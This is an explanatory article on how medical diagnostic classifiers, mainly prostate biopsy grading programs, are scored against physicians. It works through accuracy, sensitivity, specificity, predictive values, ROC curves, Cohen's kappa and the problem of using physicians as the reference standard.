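# How Cancer Classifiers Are Scored Against Physicians: Accuracy, Sensitivity, Specificity and Their Limits

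## What a diagnostic classifier decides and how its errors are counted

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that assigns a medical case to a category. In cancer medicine, the case may be a photograph of a mole, a mammogram, an MRI scan of the prostate or a digital image of biopsy tissue. The categories may be "cancer" and "no cancer" or, if cancer is already confirmed, "severe" and "not severe". Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large numbers of labeled examples.

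Physicians made these judgements long before any program did, so developers and regulators usually score a classifier by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians. The measures they use are older than the programs. The biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced the terms sensitivity and specificity in 1947, and radar engineers developed the ROC curve during the Second World War. The calculations require only division, but the results are harder to interpret because a score also depends on how common severe disease is among the patients in the test and on who supplied the answers counted as correct.

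### From an image to a verdict

A classifier converts an image or patient record into a long list of numbers, then combines them into a single score using weights learned from the training examples. Scores often run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the case looks more like the positive training examples. The program classifies cases above a chosen threshold as positive and the rest as negative. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, used a typical classifier of this kind, though for knees rather than cancer. A neural network gave each X-ray a probability of osteoarthritis, with the threshold set at 0.5. The network does not determine this threshold. Lowering it to 0.3 would leave the scores unchanged but flag more knees, some of them healthy.

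"Positive" is only a label for the category that the test looks for. *Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* describes the choice of category as arbitrary, but in cancer studies the positive category is normally the worse diagnosis.

Severity usually has more than two levels. Pathologists, the physicians who examine tissue under the microscope, sort prostate cancers into five grade groups, for example, and researchers who want a yes-or-no question have to choose where to divide that scale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic devices, allows this in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), where the "target condition" of a test may be a stage of a disease as well as the disease itself.

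The cut discards information. If "severe" means grade group 3 or higher, mistaking a group 5 tumour for group 1 counts as one error, and so does placing a borderline group 3 tumour just below the cut. Confusing group 4 with group 5 counts as no error. If the cut moves up to group 4, group 3 tumours no longer count as severe, although neither the tumours nor the classifier's scores have changed.

Cases in the middle of the scale cause the most trouble, as in the knee study. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 4. Baltay and colleagues picked 50 images from a public collection, counting grade 0 as healthy and grades 2 to 4 as diseased, and leaving out the ambiguous grade 1. One radiologist and two radiology residents then regraded the same images and put 23 of them in grade 1. The researchers dropped those 23 from their main analysis and ran two checks, one counting them all as healthy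 and the other counting them all as diseased.

Fifty-one high-school students in Hungary read the X-rays. Without help from the classifier, they were right 60.4% of the time by the collection's original labels, and 78.4% of the time by the panel's grades on the 27 images that remained. Their answers were the same in both calculations, so the gain comes partly from the new labels and partly from removing the images the panel found doubtful. The two percentages alone do not show how much each change contributed. When a test itself returns unclear results, the FDA warns against discarding those results. One option it offers is to report two sets of scores, one counting the unclear results as positive and the other counting them as negative.

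### The two-by-two table

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 cancer patients, a later tissue examination shows that 100 have severe disease and 900 do not. That examination is the reference standard, the usual term for whatever is treated as the truth when scoring a classifier. The classifier, using only a scan of each patient, labels 170 patients severe and is right about 80 of them.

| | Severe by the reference standard | Not severe by the reference standard | Total |
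|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: "severe" | 80 true positives (TP) | 90 false positives (FP) | 170 |
| Classifier: "not severe" | 20 false negatives (FN) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false negative is a severe case that the classifier misses, and a false positive is a case it wrongly flags as severe. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial built on constructed data, derives more than twenty measures from the same four counts. Six of them are enough to follow nearly any comparison between classifiers and physicians.

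| Measure | What it gives | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all patients with a right verdict | (TP + TN) / all patients | 890 / 1,000 = 89.0% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of severe patients whom the classifier calls severe | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of non-severe patients whom the classifier calls not severe | TN / (TN + FP) | 810 / 900 = 90% |
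| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85% |
| Positive predictive value, or precision | Share of "severe" verdicts that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 170 = 47% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of "not severe" verdicts that are right | TN / (TN + FN) | 810 / 830 = 98% |

The formulas differ mainly in what they divide by. Sensitivity and specificity use the column totals of the two-by-two table, so they give the chance of a correct verdict for patients whose true condition is known. The predictive values use the row totals and give the chance that a verdict matches the patient's condition. For a patient who has just been told "severe", the top row applies, and the chance that the verdict is correct is 47%, slightly worse than even odds.

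Most of the patients this classifier flags as severe are not severe, even though it is right about 80% of severe patients and 90% of the others. This happens because the others outnumber severe patients nine to one. Among 1,000 patients, the classifier correctly flags 80 of the 100 severe cases, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 900, which adds 90 false positives.

Sensitivity and specificity are usually reported together because neither is very informative alone. A program that classifies every patient as severe has 100% sensitivity but 0% specificity, and one that classifies no patient as severe has the reverse.

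The sensitivity is also based on fewer patients than the specificity, 100 compared with 900. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives 95% intervals of about 71% to 87% for the sensitivity and 88% to 92% for the specificity. So a test on 1,000 patients can still leave a lot of doubt about how many severe cases the classifier would miss.

### Accuracy when severe cases are rare

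A rule that calls nobody severe is right about all 900 non-severe patients and wrong about all 100 severe ones, so its accuracy is 90.0%, one percentage point higher than the classifier's. Its sensitivity is 0% and its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Its positive predictive value is undefined because calculating it means dividing zero by zero. Baygin and colleagues found that a widely used software library nevertheless returns 0, 1 or "not a number", depending on one setting.

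The explanation is a matter of weights. Call the share of severe patients in the test the prevalence, here 10%. The number of true positives is the sensitivity times the number of severe patients, and the number of true negatives is the specificity times the number of non-severe patients. Add them and divide by all patients:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

In the example, accuracy is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.08 + 0.81 = 0.89. Specificity has nine times the weight of sensitivity. If the classifier caught every severe patient and raised the same number of false alarms, its accuracy would rise by only two points, to 91%.

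Suppose next that 500 of the 1,000 patients are severe, and that the classifier keeps its sensitivity of 80% and its specificity of 90%. It now finds 400 severe patients, misses 100, raises 50 false alarms and correctly clears 450 patients. Its accuracy is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 85.0%, four points lower than before. The accuracy of the rule that calls nobody severe drops from 90% to 50%, so the classifier goes from one point behind that rule to 35 points ahead. Balanced accuracy is 85% in both groups.

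A classifier is more accurate than the useless rule, which labels every case "not severe", only if its true positives outnumber its false positives. This is because each true positive corrects one of the rule's errors, while each false positive adds a new one. The condition is equivalent to a positive predictive value above 50%. In the first group, the classifier had 80 true positives and 90 false positives, so it was less accurate than the rule. With this sensitivity and specificity, the two are equally accurate at a prevalence of one in nine, and severe disease is often rarer than that.

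Real comparisons have the same problem. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a systematic review, includes a study in which Cao and colleagues compared a classifier with local radiologists on 3,705 cases, 76 of them positive. The classifier found 70 of the positive cases and the radiologists found 25. The radiologists did better on the negative cases, with a specificity of 99.3% against 94.5%. Overall accuracy was therefore 94.5% for the classifier and 97.9% for the radiologists, even though the radiologists missed two thirds of the positive cases. Calling every case negative would have matched the radiologists' accuracy, because they raised 25 false alarms and found 25 true positives.

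The Hungarian students' 78.4% was also only slightly above the 77.8% they would have scored by calling every knee diseased. The panel had graded 21 of the 27 knees left in that analysis as diseased.

Classifiers with the same total number of errors can also fail in very different ways. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a program checks 100 medical notes that clinicians have labelled safe or unsafe. The program misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms, so it agrees with the clinicians on 90 of the 100. Its sensitivity is 90% if 50 of the notes are unsafe, but 0% if only five are, because it has then missed every unsafe note.

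Balanced accuracy gives both groups of patients equal weight, however few of them are severe, so a classifier cannot score well by neglecting the smaller group. But equal weighting is also a convention. It does not reflect how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy, and no formula can determine that from the four counts alone.

The accuracy identity has a second use, as a check on published figures. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a report with an accuracy of 95%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92%: no single two-by-two table can produce all three. The identity also runs backwards, and gives the prevalence in a test for which nobody has reported it:

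prevalence = (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity)

For the first group of patients, the formula gives (0.89 − 0.90) / (0.80 − 0.90) = 0.10, which matches the actual prevalence. When sensitivity and specificity are close together, small errors in the inputs can change the result a lot. If the three figures used here are rounded to whole percentages, the true prevalence could be anything from 0% to 20%.

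Predictive values shift with prevalence even more than accuracy does. Written in the same terms, they are:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

negative predictive value = [(1 − prevalence) × specificity] / [(1 − prevalence) × specificity + prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)]

If 500 of the 1,000 patients are severe, the positive predictive value rises from 47% to 89%, and the negative predictive value falls from 98% to 82%. If only one patient in 1,000 is severe, fewer than one in 100 "severe" verdicts is correct.

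All these recalculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay constant as prevalence changes. In a clinic, a group with more severe patients often differs in other ways. The tumours may be larger, or the patients without cancer may have conditions that resemble it. These differences in "case mix" can change sensitivity and specificity, which the formulas hold constant. The FDA's guidance warns of studies that enrol only very healthy people and people with advanced disease, leaving out the intermediate cases, which are typically harder to diagnose. Such a study overestimates sensitivity and specificity, and the bias can't be detected from its two-by-two table.

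### Moving the threshold

Suppose the classifier's threshold so far was 0.5. If the 1,000 patients' scores are still on file, anyone can choose another threshold and count again. The table uses invented scores that fit the first group, which had 100 severe patients.

| Threshold | Severe patients above it (of 100) | Non-severe patients above it (of 900) | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
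|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 9 | 30% | 1% | 92.1% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 36 | 60% | 4% | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 90 | 80% | 10% | 89.0% |
| 0.3 | 90 | 225 | 90% | 25% | 76.5% |
| 0.1 | 98 | 450 | 98% | 50% | 54.8% |
| 0.0 | 100 | 900 | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |

The false-positive rate is the share of non-severe patients who get a false alarm, or 100% minus the specificity. Each row of the table shows an operating point, which is the sensitivity and specificity at one threshold. With each row down the table, the classifier catches more severe patients and raises more false alarms. A developer who tuned the threshold for accuracy would choose 0.7 and miss 40 of every 100 severe patients.

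The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis as the decision threshold changes. It starts at the bottom left, where the classifier flags nobody, and ends at the top right, where it flags everybody. A perfect classifier's curve would pass through the top left corner. The curve of a classifier that guesses at random would follow the diagonal, since it would flag severe and non-severe patients at the same rate.

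The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole curve in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen severe patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-severe patient, with ties counting as half. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The invented scores give about 0.91, because the severe patient has the higher score in about 82,300 of the 100 × 900 = 90,000 possible pairs.

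The AUC does not depend on prevalence. Baygin and colleagues took a balanced set of 200 simulated cases and repeated each negative case 99 times, which cut the prevalence from 50% to 1%, and the AUC was 0.866 both times. The AUC also does not depend on whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of disease, because only the order of the scores affects it. In another of their simulations, three sets of predicted probabilities had the same AUC of 0.825, although one set was severely overconfident and another severely underconfident.

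The AUC also counts performance at thresholds that no clinic would use. In the example, more than half of the area lies to the right of a false-positive rate of 50%, where the classifier would flag at least half of the patients without severe disease. Two classifiers with the same AUC can differ a good deal at the thresholds a clinic might use. Using a classifier on patients requires choosing one threshold. It should be chosen on one set of patients and then applied unchanged to another. Baygin and colleagues did this with simulated scores and five selection rules. Depending on the rule, the same scores in the second set gave a sensitivity from 78% to 95% and a specificity from 96% down to 81%.

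A physician who answers only yes or no has a single operating point instead of a curve. The physician's habits, such as a readiness to call doubtful cases severe, act as the threshold. The ROC plot shows this point and the classifier's curve on the same axes, so the two can be compared. A physician with a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10% lies below the curve, because at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier finds ten more of every 100 severe patients with no more false alarms. A physician with a sensitivity of 90% and the same false-positive rate lies above the curve, because no threshold lets the classifier match that sensitivity without more false alarms.

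A third physician, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 25%, lies exactly on the classifier's ROC curve. The physician's accuracy is 76.5%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier at a threshold of 0.5. But at a threshold of 0.3, the classifier has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate as the physician. The difference in accuracy at 0.5 comes from how readily each calls a case severe, and isn't evidence that either is better at telling severe from non-severe disease.

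### The physician as the truth and as the competitor

All of this assumes that each patient has been placed in the correct column of the two-by-two table. In studies of cancer classifiers, a physician often decides which patients are severe. In other studies the physician is being tested too, and a biopsy or later follow-up determines who was right.

The FDA defines a reference standard as the "best available method for establishing the presence or absence" of the condition. What qualifies depends on opinion and practice in the medical, laboratory and regulatory community. The standard can be a single test or a combination that includes follow-up of the patient. It can also be criteria set by an expert panel, provided the panel works independently of the new test's results. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a classifier for diabetic eye disease whose developers checked it against the majority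 view of at least seven ophthalmologists.

We can use invented counts from the FDA's guidance to work out what happens when the physician changes roles. The original example compares a new test with an older method for 220 people. In our version, a classifier replaces the new test, a physician replaces the older method, and a biopsy serves as the reference standard.

| Classifier | Physician | Patients | Severe by biopsy | Not severe by biopsy |
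|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Severe | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Severe | Not severe | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Not severe | Severe | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Not severe | Not severe | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The first comparison uses the physician's judgment as the reference standard and ignores the biopsies. The physician called 44 patients severe and the classifier agreed on 40, so its sensitivity is 90.9%. The classifier also agreed on 171 of the 176 patients the physician called not severe, so its specificity is 97.2%. All nine disagreements count as the classifier's errors, because the physician is correct by definition.

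If biopsy replaces the physician's diagnosis as the reference standard, both the classifier and the physician can be scored. The classifier finds 44 of the 51 severe patients (86.3%) and correctly rules out severe disease in 168 of the 169 others (99.4%). The physician finds 40 of the 51 (78.4%) and correctly rules out severe disease in 165 of the 169 (97.6%). The five patients whom only the classifier called severe counted as its false positives when the physician's diagnosis was the standard. Biopsy shows that all five have severe disease, so they now count among the physician's eleven missed cases. The classifier was right about eight of the nine patients on whom the two disagreed.

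The scoring against the physician also did not count as errors seven patients whom both the classifier and the physician misdiagnosed, six with severe disease and one without. The classifier made nine errors in the first scoring and eight in the second, but only one patient is on both lists. A study that uses physicians' diagnoses as the reference standard cannot show that a classifier outperforms those physicians, because every case that the classifier gets right and they get wrong is counted as a classifier error.

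The FDA advises against sending only the nine disputed patients for biopsy and correcting the table accordingly. Agreement in the example would rise from 95.9% to 99.5%, but the 211 patients on whom classifier and physician agreed would go unchecked, including the seven whom both misdiagnosed. These corrections can only turn disagreements into agreements, so agreement would rise even if a coin toss settled the disputes. Biopsies of the disputed cases do show whether the classifier or the physician is right more often, but to estimate sensitivity and specificity, researchers also have to check at least a sample of the agreed cases.

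When the physician's opinion is only a point of comparison and not the best available evidence, the FDA wants the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" used in place of sensitivity and specificity, although the calculations are the same. Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, take the same position on medical AI and would drop claims of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in such cases. Statisticians may also subtract the agreement expected by chance, which is important in grading prostate biopsies.

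In some studies, some physicians set the reference standard and others are scored against it. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care*, two physicians in Brazil judged each referral independently and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The researchers then scored both the AI and the human gatekeepers against the result. This is fairer than treating the gatekeepers' own decisions as the truth, because their errors can be counted too. But the standard is still a medical opinion, and if all the physicians make the same mistake, an AI that avoids it is marked wrong.

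Much of cancer diagnosis is hard to check against anything firmer than expert opinion. Even a biopsy result is a pathologist's reading of the tissue. In the magazine Cancerworld, Adewole Adamson of the University of Texas pointed out that classifiers learn from such readings and are then tested against them, while the underlying problem, the lack of a "histopathological gold standard", remains unsolved.

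## Grading prostate biopsies: severity scored against pathologists

Doctors judge the severity of prostate cancer almost entirely from a pathologist's reading of tissue. A urologist typically takes 12 to 18 thin needle samples, called cores, from different parts of the prostate. The pathologist looks at how the glands in each core are structured and assigns the cancer to one or more patterns. In pattern 3 the glands are separate and well formed, in pattern 4 they are fused or poorly formed, and in pattern 5 the cancer has mostly stopped making glands.

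The Gleason score is the sum of the most common pattern and a second one. A score of 3+4=7 means mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4, and 4+3=7 means the reverse. If there is only one pattern, it counts twice. Pathologists stopped using patterns 1 and 2 in 2005, so the scale now runs from 6 to 10. In 2014 the International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) simplified the scale into five grade groups.

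| Grade group | Gleason score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 (3+3) |
| 2 | 7 (3+4) |
| 3 | 7 (4+3) |
| 4 | 8 (4+4, 3+5 or 5+3) |
| 5 | 9 or 10 |

According to the review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, many studies separate group 1 from groups 2 to 5 because that line roughly divides patients suited to active surveillance (regular checks instead of immediate treatment) from candidates for surgery. If a group 1 cancer is graded too high, the patient may have his prostate removed for no benefit.

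No laboratory test can determine the grade. Special stains help a pathologist decide whether a few unusual glands are cancer, but the grade is a judgement about shapes and proportions. If a surgeon later removes the prostate, a pathologist can grade the whole tumour, but that grade is also a judgement and is available only for patients who had the operation. Biopsy grades also serve as the reference standard for other tests, such as prostate MRI.

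Pathologists also disagree considerably. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2026) cites a Dutch study of 35,258 patients in which grading at more than half of the laboratories differed significantly from the national average. In 71% of laboratories, pathologists differed significantly from one another in how often they assigned grade group 1.

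### A test on 150 slides

In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that marks suspected cancer on a biopsy slide and suggests a grade group. Several of the researchers work for its developer, the Singapore company Qritive. The classifier was trained on 2,115 slides from India, on which 27 pathologists had outlined benign tissue and Gleason patterns. The test used 150 other slides from the same biobank, scanned on the same model of scanner.

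Two specialists in genitourinary pathology read all 150 slides independently and resolved their differences by discussion. They judged 41 slides benign and 109 cancerous, and these judgments served as the reference standard. Eleven other pathologists read the same slides without help from the classifier, and the researchers compared the classifier with the majority view of the eleven.

| | Classifier | Majority of 11 pathologists |
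|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for cancer | 109/109 = 100% | 107/109 = 98.2% |
| Specificity for cancer | 38/41 = 92.7% | 39/41 = 95.1% |
| Accuracy | 147/150 = 98.0% | 146/150 = 97.3% |

The two cancers the pathologists missed were small spots of pattern 3. The classifier's three false alarms came from folded tissue and a staining fault, and it put two of those benign slides in grade group 5. Its developers had favoured sensitivity by labelling two suspicious but non-cancerous findings in the training slides as pattern 3, so that the program would flag them for review.

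The classifier and the pathologists differed in specificity by one slide. There were only 41 benign slides, so each one accounts for 2.4 percentage points, and the Wilson formula gives 95% intervals of about 81% to 97% for the classifier and 84% to 99% for the pathologists. These are too few slides to show which of the two raises fewer false alarms. Saraf and colleagues had set a limit of 5% false positives and reported that the classifier slightly exceeded it, at 7.3%, which is three false alarms when two would have met the limit. Estimating specificity to within about three percentage points either way would take roughly 290 benign slides.

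The published interval for the perfect sensitivity runs from 100.0% to 100.0%, apparently because it was computed by resampling. Resampling cases from a set with no misses can never produce a miss. The Wilson interval is 97% to 100%, so the result is compatible with a classifier that misses three cancers in every hundred.

More than half of the cancers belonged to groups 4 and 5, which tend to be extensive and hard to overlook, and only four belonged to group 1. The two cancers the pathologists missed seem to have been in group 1. If so, the majority missed half of the group 1 slides, and either the classifier or the pathologists could perform quite differently in a laboratory that sees many such cancers. A majority vote of eleven pathologists also differs from routine practice, where usually one pathologist reads the slide and no colleagues can outvote a mistake.

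Detecting cancer was the easier half of the task. The next table compares the classifier's grades with those of the two specialists.

| Classifier's verdict | Benign | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
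| Group 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 36 |
| Specialists' total | 41 | 4 | 24 | 24 | 19 | 38 |

The classifier matched the specialists' grade on 57 of the 109 cancers (52.3%). It graded 47 too high and five too low. It never assigned group 1, and it graded 16 of the 24 group 2 cancers as group 3. In seven of those 16, it mistook small areas of pattern 3 for pattern 4. On a slide with little cancer, a few misread glands can change the score from 3+4 to 4+3.

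### Agreement on a five-step scale

Sensitivity and specificity need a yes-or-no question, so researchers usually score grading with Cohen's kappa. It measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected if two raters assigned grades at random in their usual proportions. The classifier and the specialists agreed on 95 of the 150 slides, 38 benign and 57 cancerous, so the observed agreement is 63.3%. The chance agreement is the product of the two raters' shares for each category, summed over all categories. The classifier put 64 slides in group 5 and the specialists put 38 there, so they would agree on group 5 by chance for 64/150 × 38/150 = 10.8% of slides. The total for all six categories is 22.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.633 − 0.227)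 / (1 − 0.227) = 0.53.

Human pathologists agree with one another at about that level. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* cites kappas of 0.4 to 0.5 between general pathologists and 0.6 to 0.7 between specialists. The same study compared an AI system's grades with those of pathologists in routine work at two hospital sites and found kappas of 0.5 and 0.4.

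Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. Weighted kappa charges more for large ones. In the quadratic version, the penalty for a disagreement between grade i and grade j on a scale with k steps is

penalty = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

With five grade groups, confusing group 1 with group 2 costs 1/16, and confusing group 1 with group 5 costs 16/16, sixteen times as much. The score compares the total penalty with the total expected by chance:

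weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of observed penalties) / (sum of penalties expected by chance)

Researchers usually add benign as grade 0, which makes six grades. The divisor then becomes 25, but it cancels out, so we can just count squared steps. The disagreements in the table add up to 158 squared steps, against about 1,200 expected by chance, which gives 1 − 158/1,200 = 0.87. Nearly a third of the 158 comes from the two benign slides that the classifier put in group 5, which add 25 each. The 38 cancers that it misgraded by a single step add only 38 in total.

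If penalties rise in proportion to the distance instead of its square, kappa is 0.76. The same 150 verdicts therefore score 0.53, 0.76 or 0.87 depending on the version of kappa, so a quadratic kappa of 0.87 for a classifier isn't comparable to a plain kappa of 0.6 for pathologists.

Squaring the distance between grades is a convention, and it fits the medicine rather badly. The formula penalizes an error of one grade group least, but the step from group 1 to group 2 may take a patient from surveillance to surgery. Squaring also removes the direction of an error, so a classifier that graded 26 cancers too high and 26 too low could have had much the same kappa as this one, which nearly always erred upwards. Saraf and colleagues similarly note that their weighted kappas do not fully reflect what systematic overgrading would mean for patients.

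### Why kappa depends on the case mix

Suppose two raters sort 100 slides into "severe" and "not severe" and agree on 90 of them.

| | Both say severe | Only one says severe | Both say not severe | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each calls half of the slides severe | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Each calls a tenth of the slides severe | 5 | 10 | 85 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |

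In the first row, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%. In the second row, it is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, because two raters who rarely say "severe" will agree on most slides regardless of what the slides show. That leaves 18 percentage points of possible agreement above chance, and the raters achieved 8 of them.

The drop in kappa from 0.80 to 0.44 partly reflects weaker agreement on severe slides. In the first row, each rater confirms 45 of the other's 50 severe slides. In the second, each confirms only five of ten. A fairer comparison treats the first rater as the reference standard and holds the second rater's sensitivity and specificity at 90% while the severe share falls from half to a tenth. The second rater then finds nine of the ten severe slides and raises nine false alarms. Agreement is still 90%, but kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.59 because severe slides are rarer,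 even though the second rater is no worse at recognizing severe or non-severe slides.

On the full grading scale, benign slides instead raise quadratic kappa, because they sit far from the severe cancers and are mostly easy to recognize. Leaving the 41 benign slides out of the Indian test lowers kappa from 0.87 to about 0.69, even though that also removes the two most heavily penalized mistakes. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern with another classifier in two groups of Swedish patients. Kappa was 0.86 in both groups with benign cores included, but 0.71 and 0.68 on cancers alone. A kappa in the high 0.80s for "grading" therefore partly measures how well a classifier tells cancer from benign tissue.

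### Cutting five grades into two

The grading table can be split at any point, and each split turns the same program into a different classifier. The last column excludes benign slides and shows the share of less severe cancers that the classifier labeled as less severe.

| "Severe" means | Sensitivity | Specificity, all slides | Specificity, cancers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cancer | 109/109 = 100% | 38/41 = 92.7% | – |
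| Group 2 or higher | 105/105 = 100% | 38/45 = 84.4% | 0/4 = 0% |
| Group 3 or higher | 78/81 = 96.3% | 46/69 = 66.7% | 7/28 = 25.0% |
| Group 4 or higher | 56/57 = 98.2% | 80/93 = 86.0% | 41/52 = 78.8% |
| Group 5 | 36/38 = 94.7% | 84/112 = 75.0% | 45/71 = 63.4% |

The cut at group 2 is closest to the treatment decision, and there the classifier scores well, with a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 84.4% and an accuracy of 95.3%. But all 38 of its correct "not severe" results were on benign slides, and it classified all four cancers that might have qualified for surveillance as severe. Four slides are too few to estimate a rate, though a program that never assigns group 1 is unlikely to do well on a larger sample of such cancers. The cut also hides most of the grading errors, because 48 of the 52 misgraded cancers stay on the correct side of it and count as right.

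Sensitivity barely changes from row to row because this classifier tends to grade too high, so it seldom misses a severe case. For a grader who tends to grade too low, the choice of cutoff can change sensitivity greatly. If the classifier's grades were the reference standard, the two specialists' sensitivity, calculated from the same table, would be 97% for any cancer, 94% for group 2 or higher, 77% for group 3 or higher and 56% for group 5. A reader can learn little from a published sensitivity for "severe" prostate cancer without knowing where the researchers set the cutoff and whether they included benign slides among the negatives.

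Changing the threshold on the classifier's score can't make up for a badly chosen grade cutoff, because the difficulty lies in the tissue. In *Automated Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies using Deep Learning* (2019), a classifier separated benign from cancerous samples with an AUC of 0.977, but its AUC was 0.871 with the cutoff at grade group 2. AUC covers all score thresholds, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the classifier's worse performance on the second task.

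### The PANDA challenge

The best-known attempt to score many grading programs at once was the PANDA challenge, a public competition held in 2020. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, gave developers 10,616 graded biopsies from the Netherlands and Sweden. The competition drew 1,290 participants, and within ten days one team's program agreed with specialist pathologists at a quadratic kappa above 0.90. The organizers then chose 15 teams and ran their programs on biopsies the developers had never seen.

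On new biopsies from the same two centres, the average kappa was 0.931. On external biopsies it was 0.862 in the United States and 0.868 at another Swedish hospital. Specificity fell much more steeply. A representative program, chosen for its median balanced accuracy, had a specificity for cancer of 92.9% on biopsies from the same two centres, 84.3% on the external Swedish ones and 75.2% on the American ones. It raised about 63 false alarms among the 254 benign American biopsies.

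This barely lowered kappa, because the programs mostly put the misjudged benign biopsies in group 1, one step from benign. Twenty American pathologists also graded 237 of the US cases, and their average kappa was 0.820, against 0.828 for the programs. But the representative program had a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 75.0%, compared with 91.9% and 95.0% for the representative pathologist. The program therefore missed fewer cancers but called 25% of benign biopsies cancerous, against the pathologist's 5%. Bulten and colleagues suspected that the programs' thresholds, which the teams had tuned only on European biopsies, did not suit the American ones.

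Several teams also treated the training grades as unreliable. Where a pathologist's grade differed sharply from their program's prediction, they dropped the biopsy from training or changed its grade. This may remove real mistakes, but it can also keep a program from learning from cases it got wrong.

### When another pathologist sets the reference standard

The 2019 study had already shown how much the choice of pathologist can matter. Two pathologists had graded the same 245 tissue samples independently and never reconciled their grades, so the researchers scored their classifier against each. Its quadratic kappa was 0.711 against the first pathologist and 0.639 against the second. An older program had scored 0.71 and 0.75 on the same samples, so the two programs tied when judged against the first pathologist, but the older one did clearly better against the second.

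Two research plans for the same classifier, both published in 2025 and led from the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, set out ways to test for this in advance. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025) posted their plan, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, in July 2024 and froze the classifier in August, before unlocking the test biopsies. The biopsies came from many hospitals, each with its own pathologists. If the classifier scores worse at one hospital, the cause may be that hospital's slides and scanner, or its pathologists may grade differently.

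To separate the two explanations, one lead pathologist, Lars Egevad, regraded between 41 and 72 slides from each of nine hospital collections. The researchers planned to score the classifier once against the local grades and once against Egevad's. A gap between hospitals comes from the local pathologists if it disappears in the second scoring, while a gap that remains suggests an effect of the slides, the scanner or chance in a small sample.

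The weakness is that Egevad had also graded the Stockholm collection, the largest source of training slides. A classifier that had learned one specialist's grading habits would agree well with that specialist on any set of slides. PANDA offers some reassurance. Egevad graded both its Swedish training slides and its external Swedish test set, but the programs' kappa on that test set was hardly higher than on the American set, which a panel of other specialists had graded.

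The plan has two further checks. In the first, the researchers add the classifier to a panel of pathologists and calculate the agreement between every pair of members. In the second, a specialist regrades the slides on which the classifier made a marked error, which means calling a slide benign when the reference is group 2 or higher, or the reverse. The specialist does not see the original grade or the classifier's. Regrading can uncover typing errors and mixed-up slides, but like the rechecks of disputed cases that the FDA advises against, it can only raise the classifier's score.

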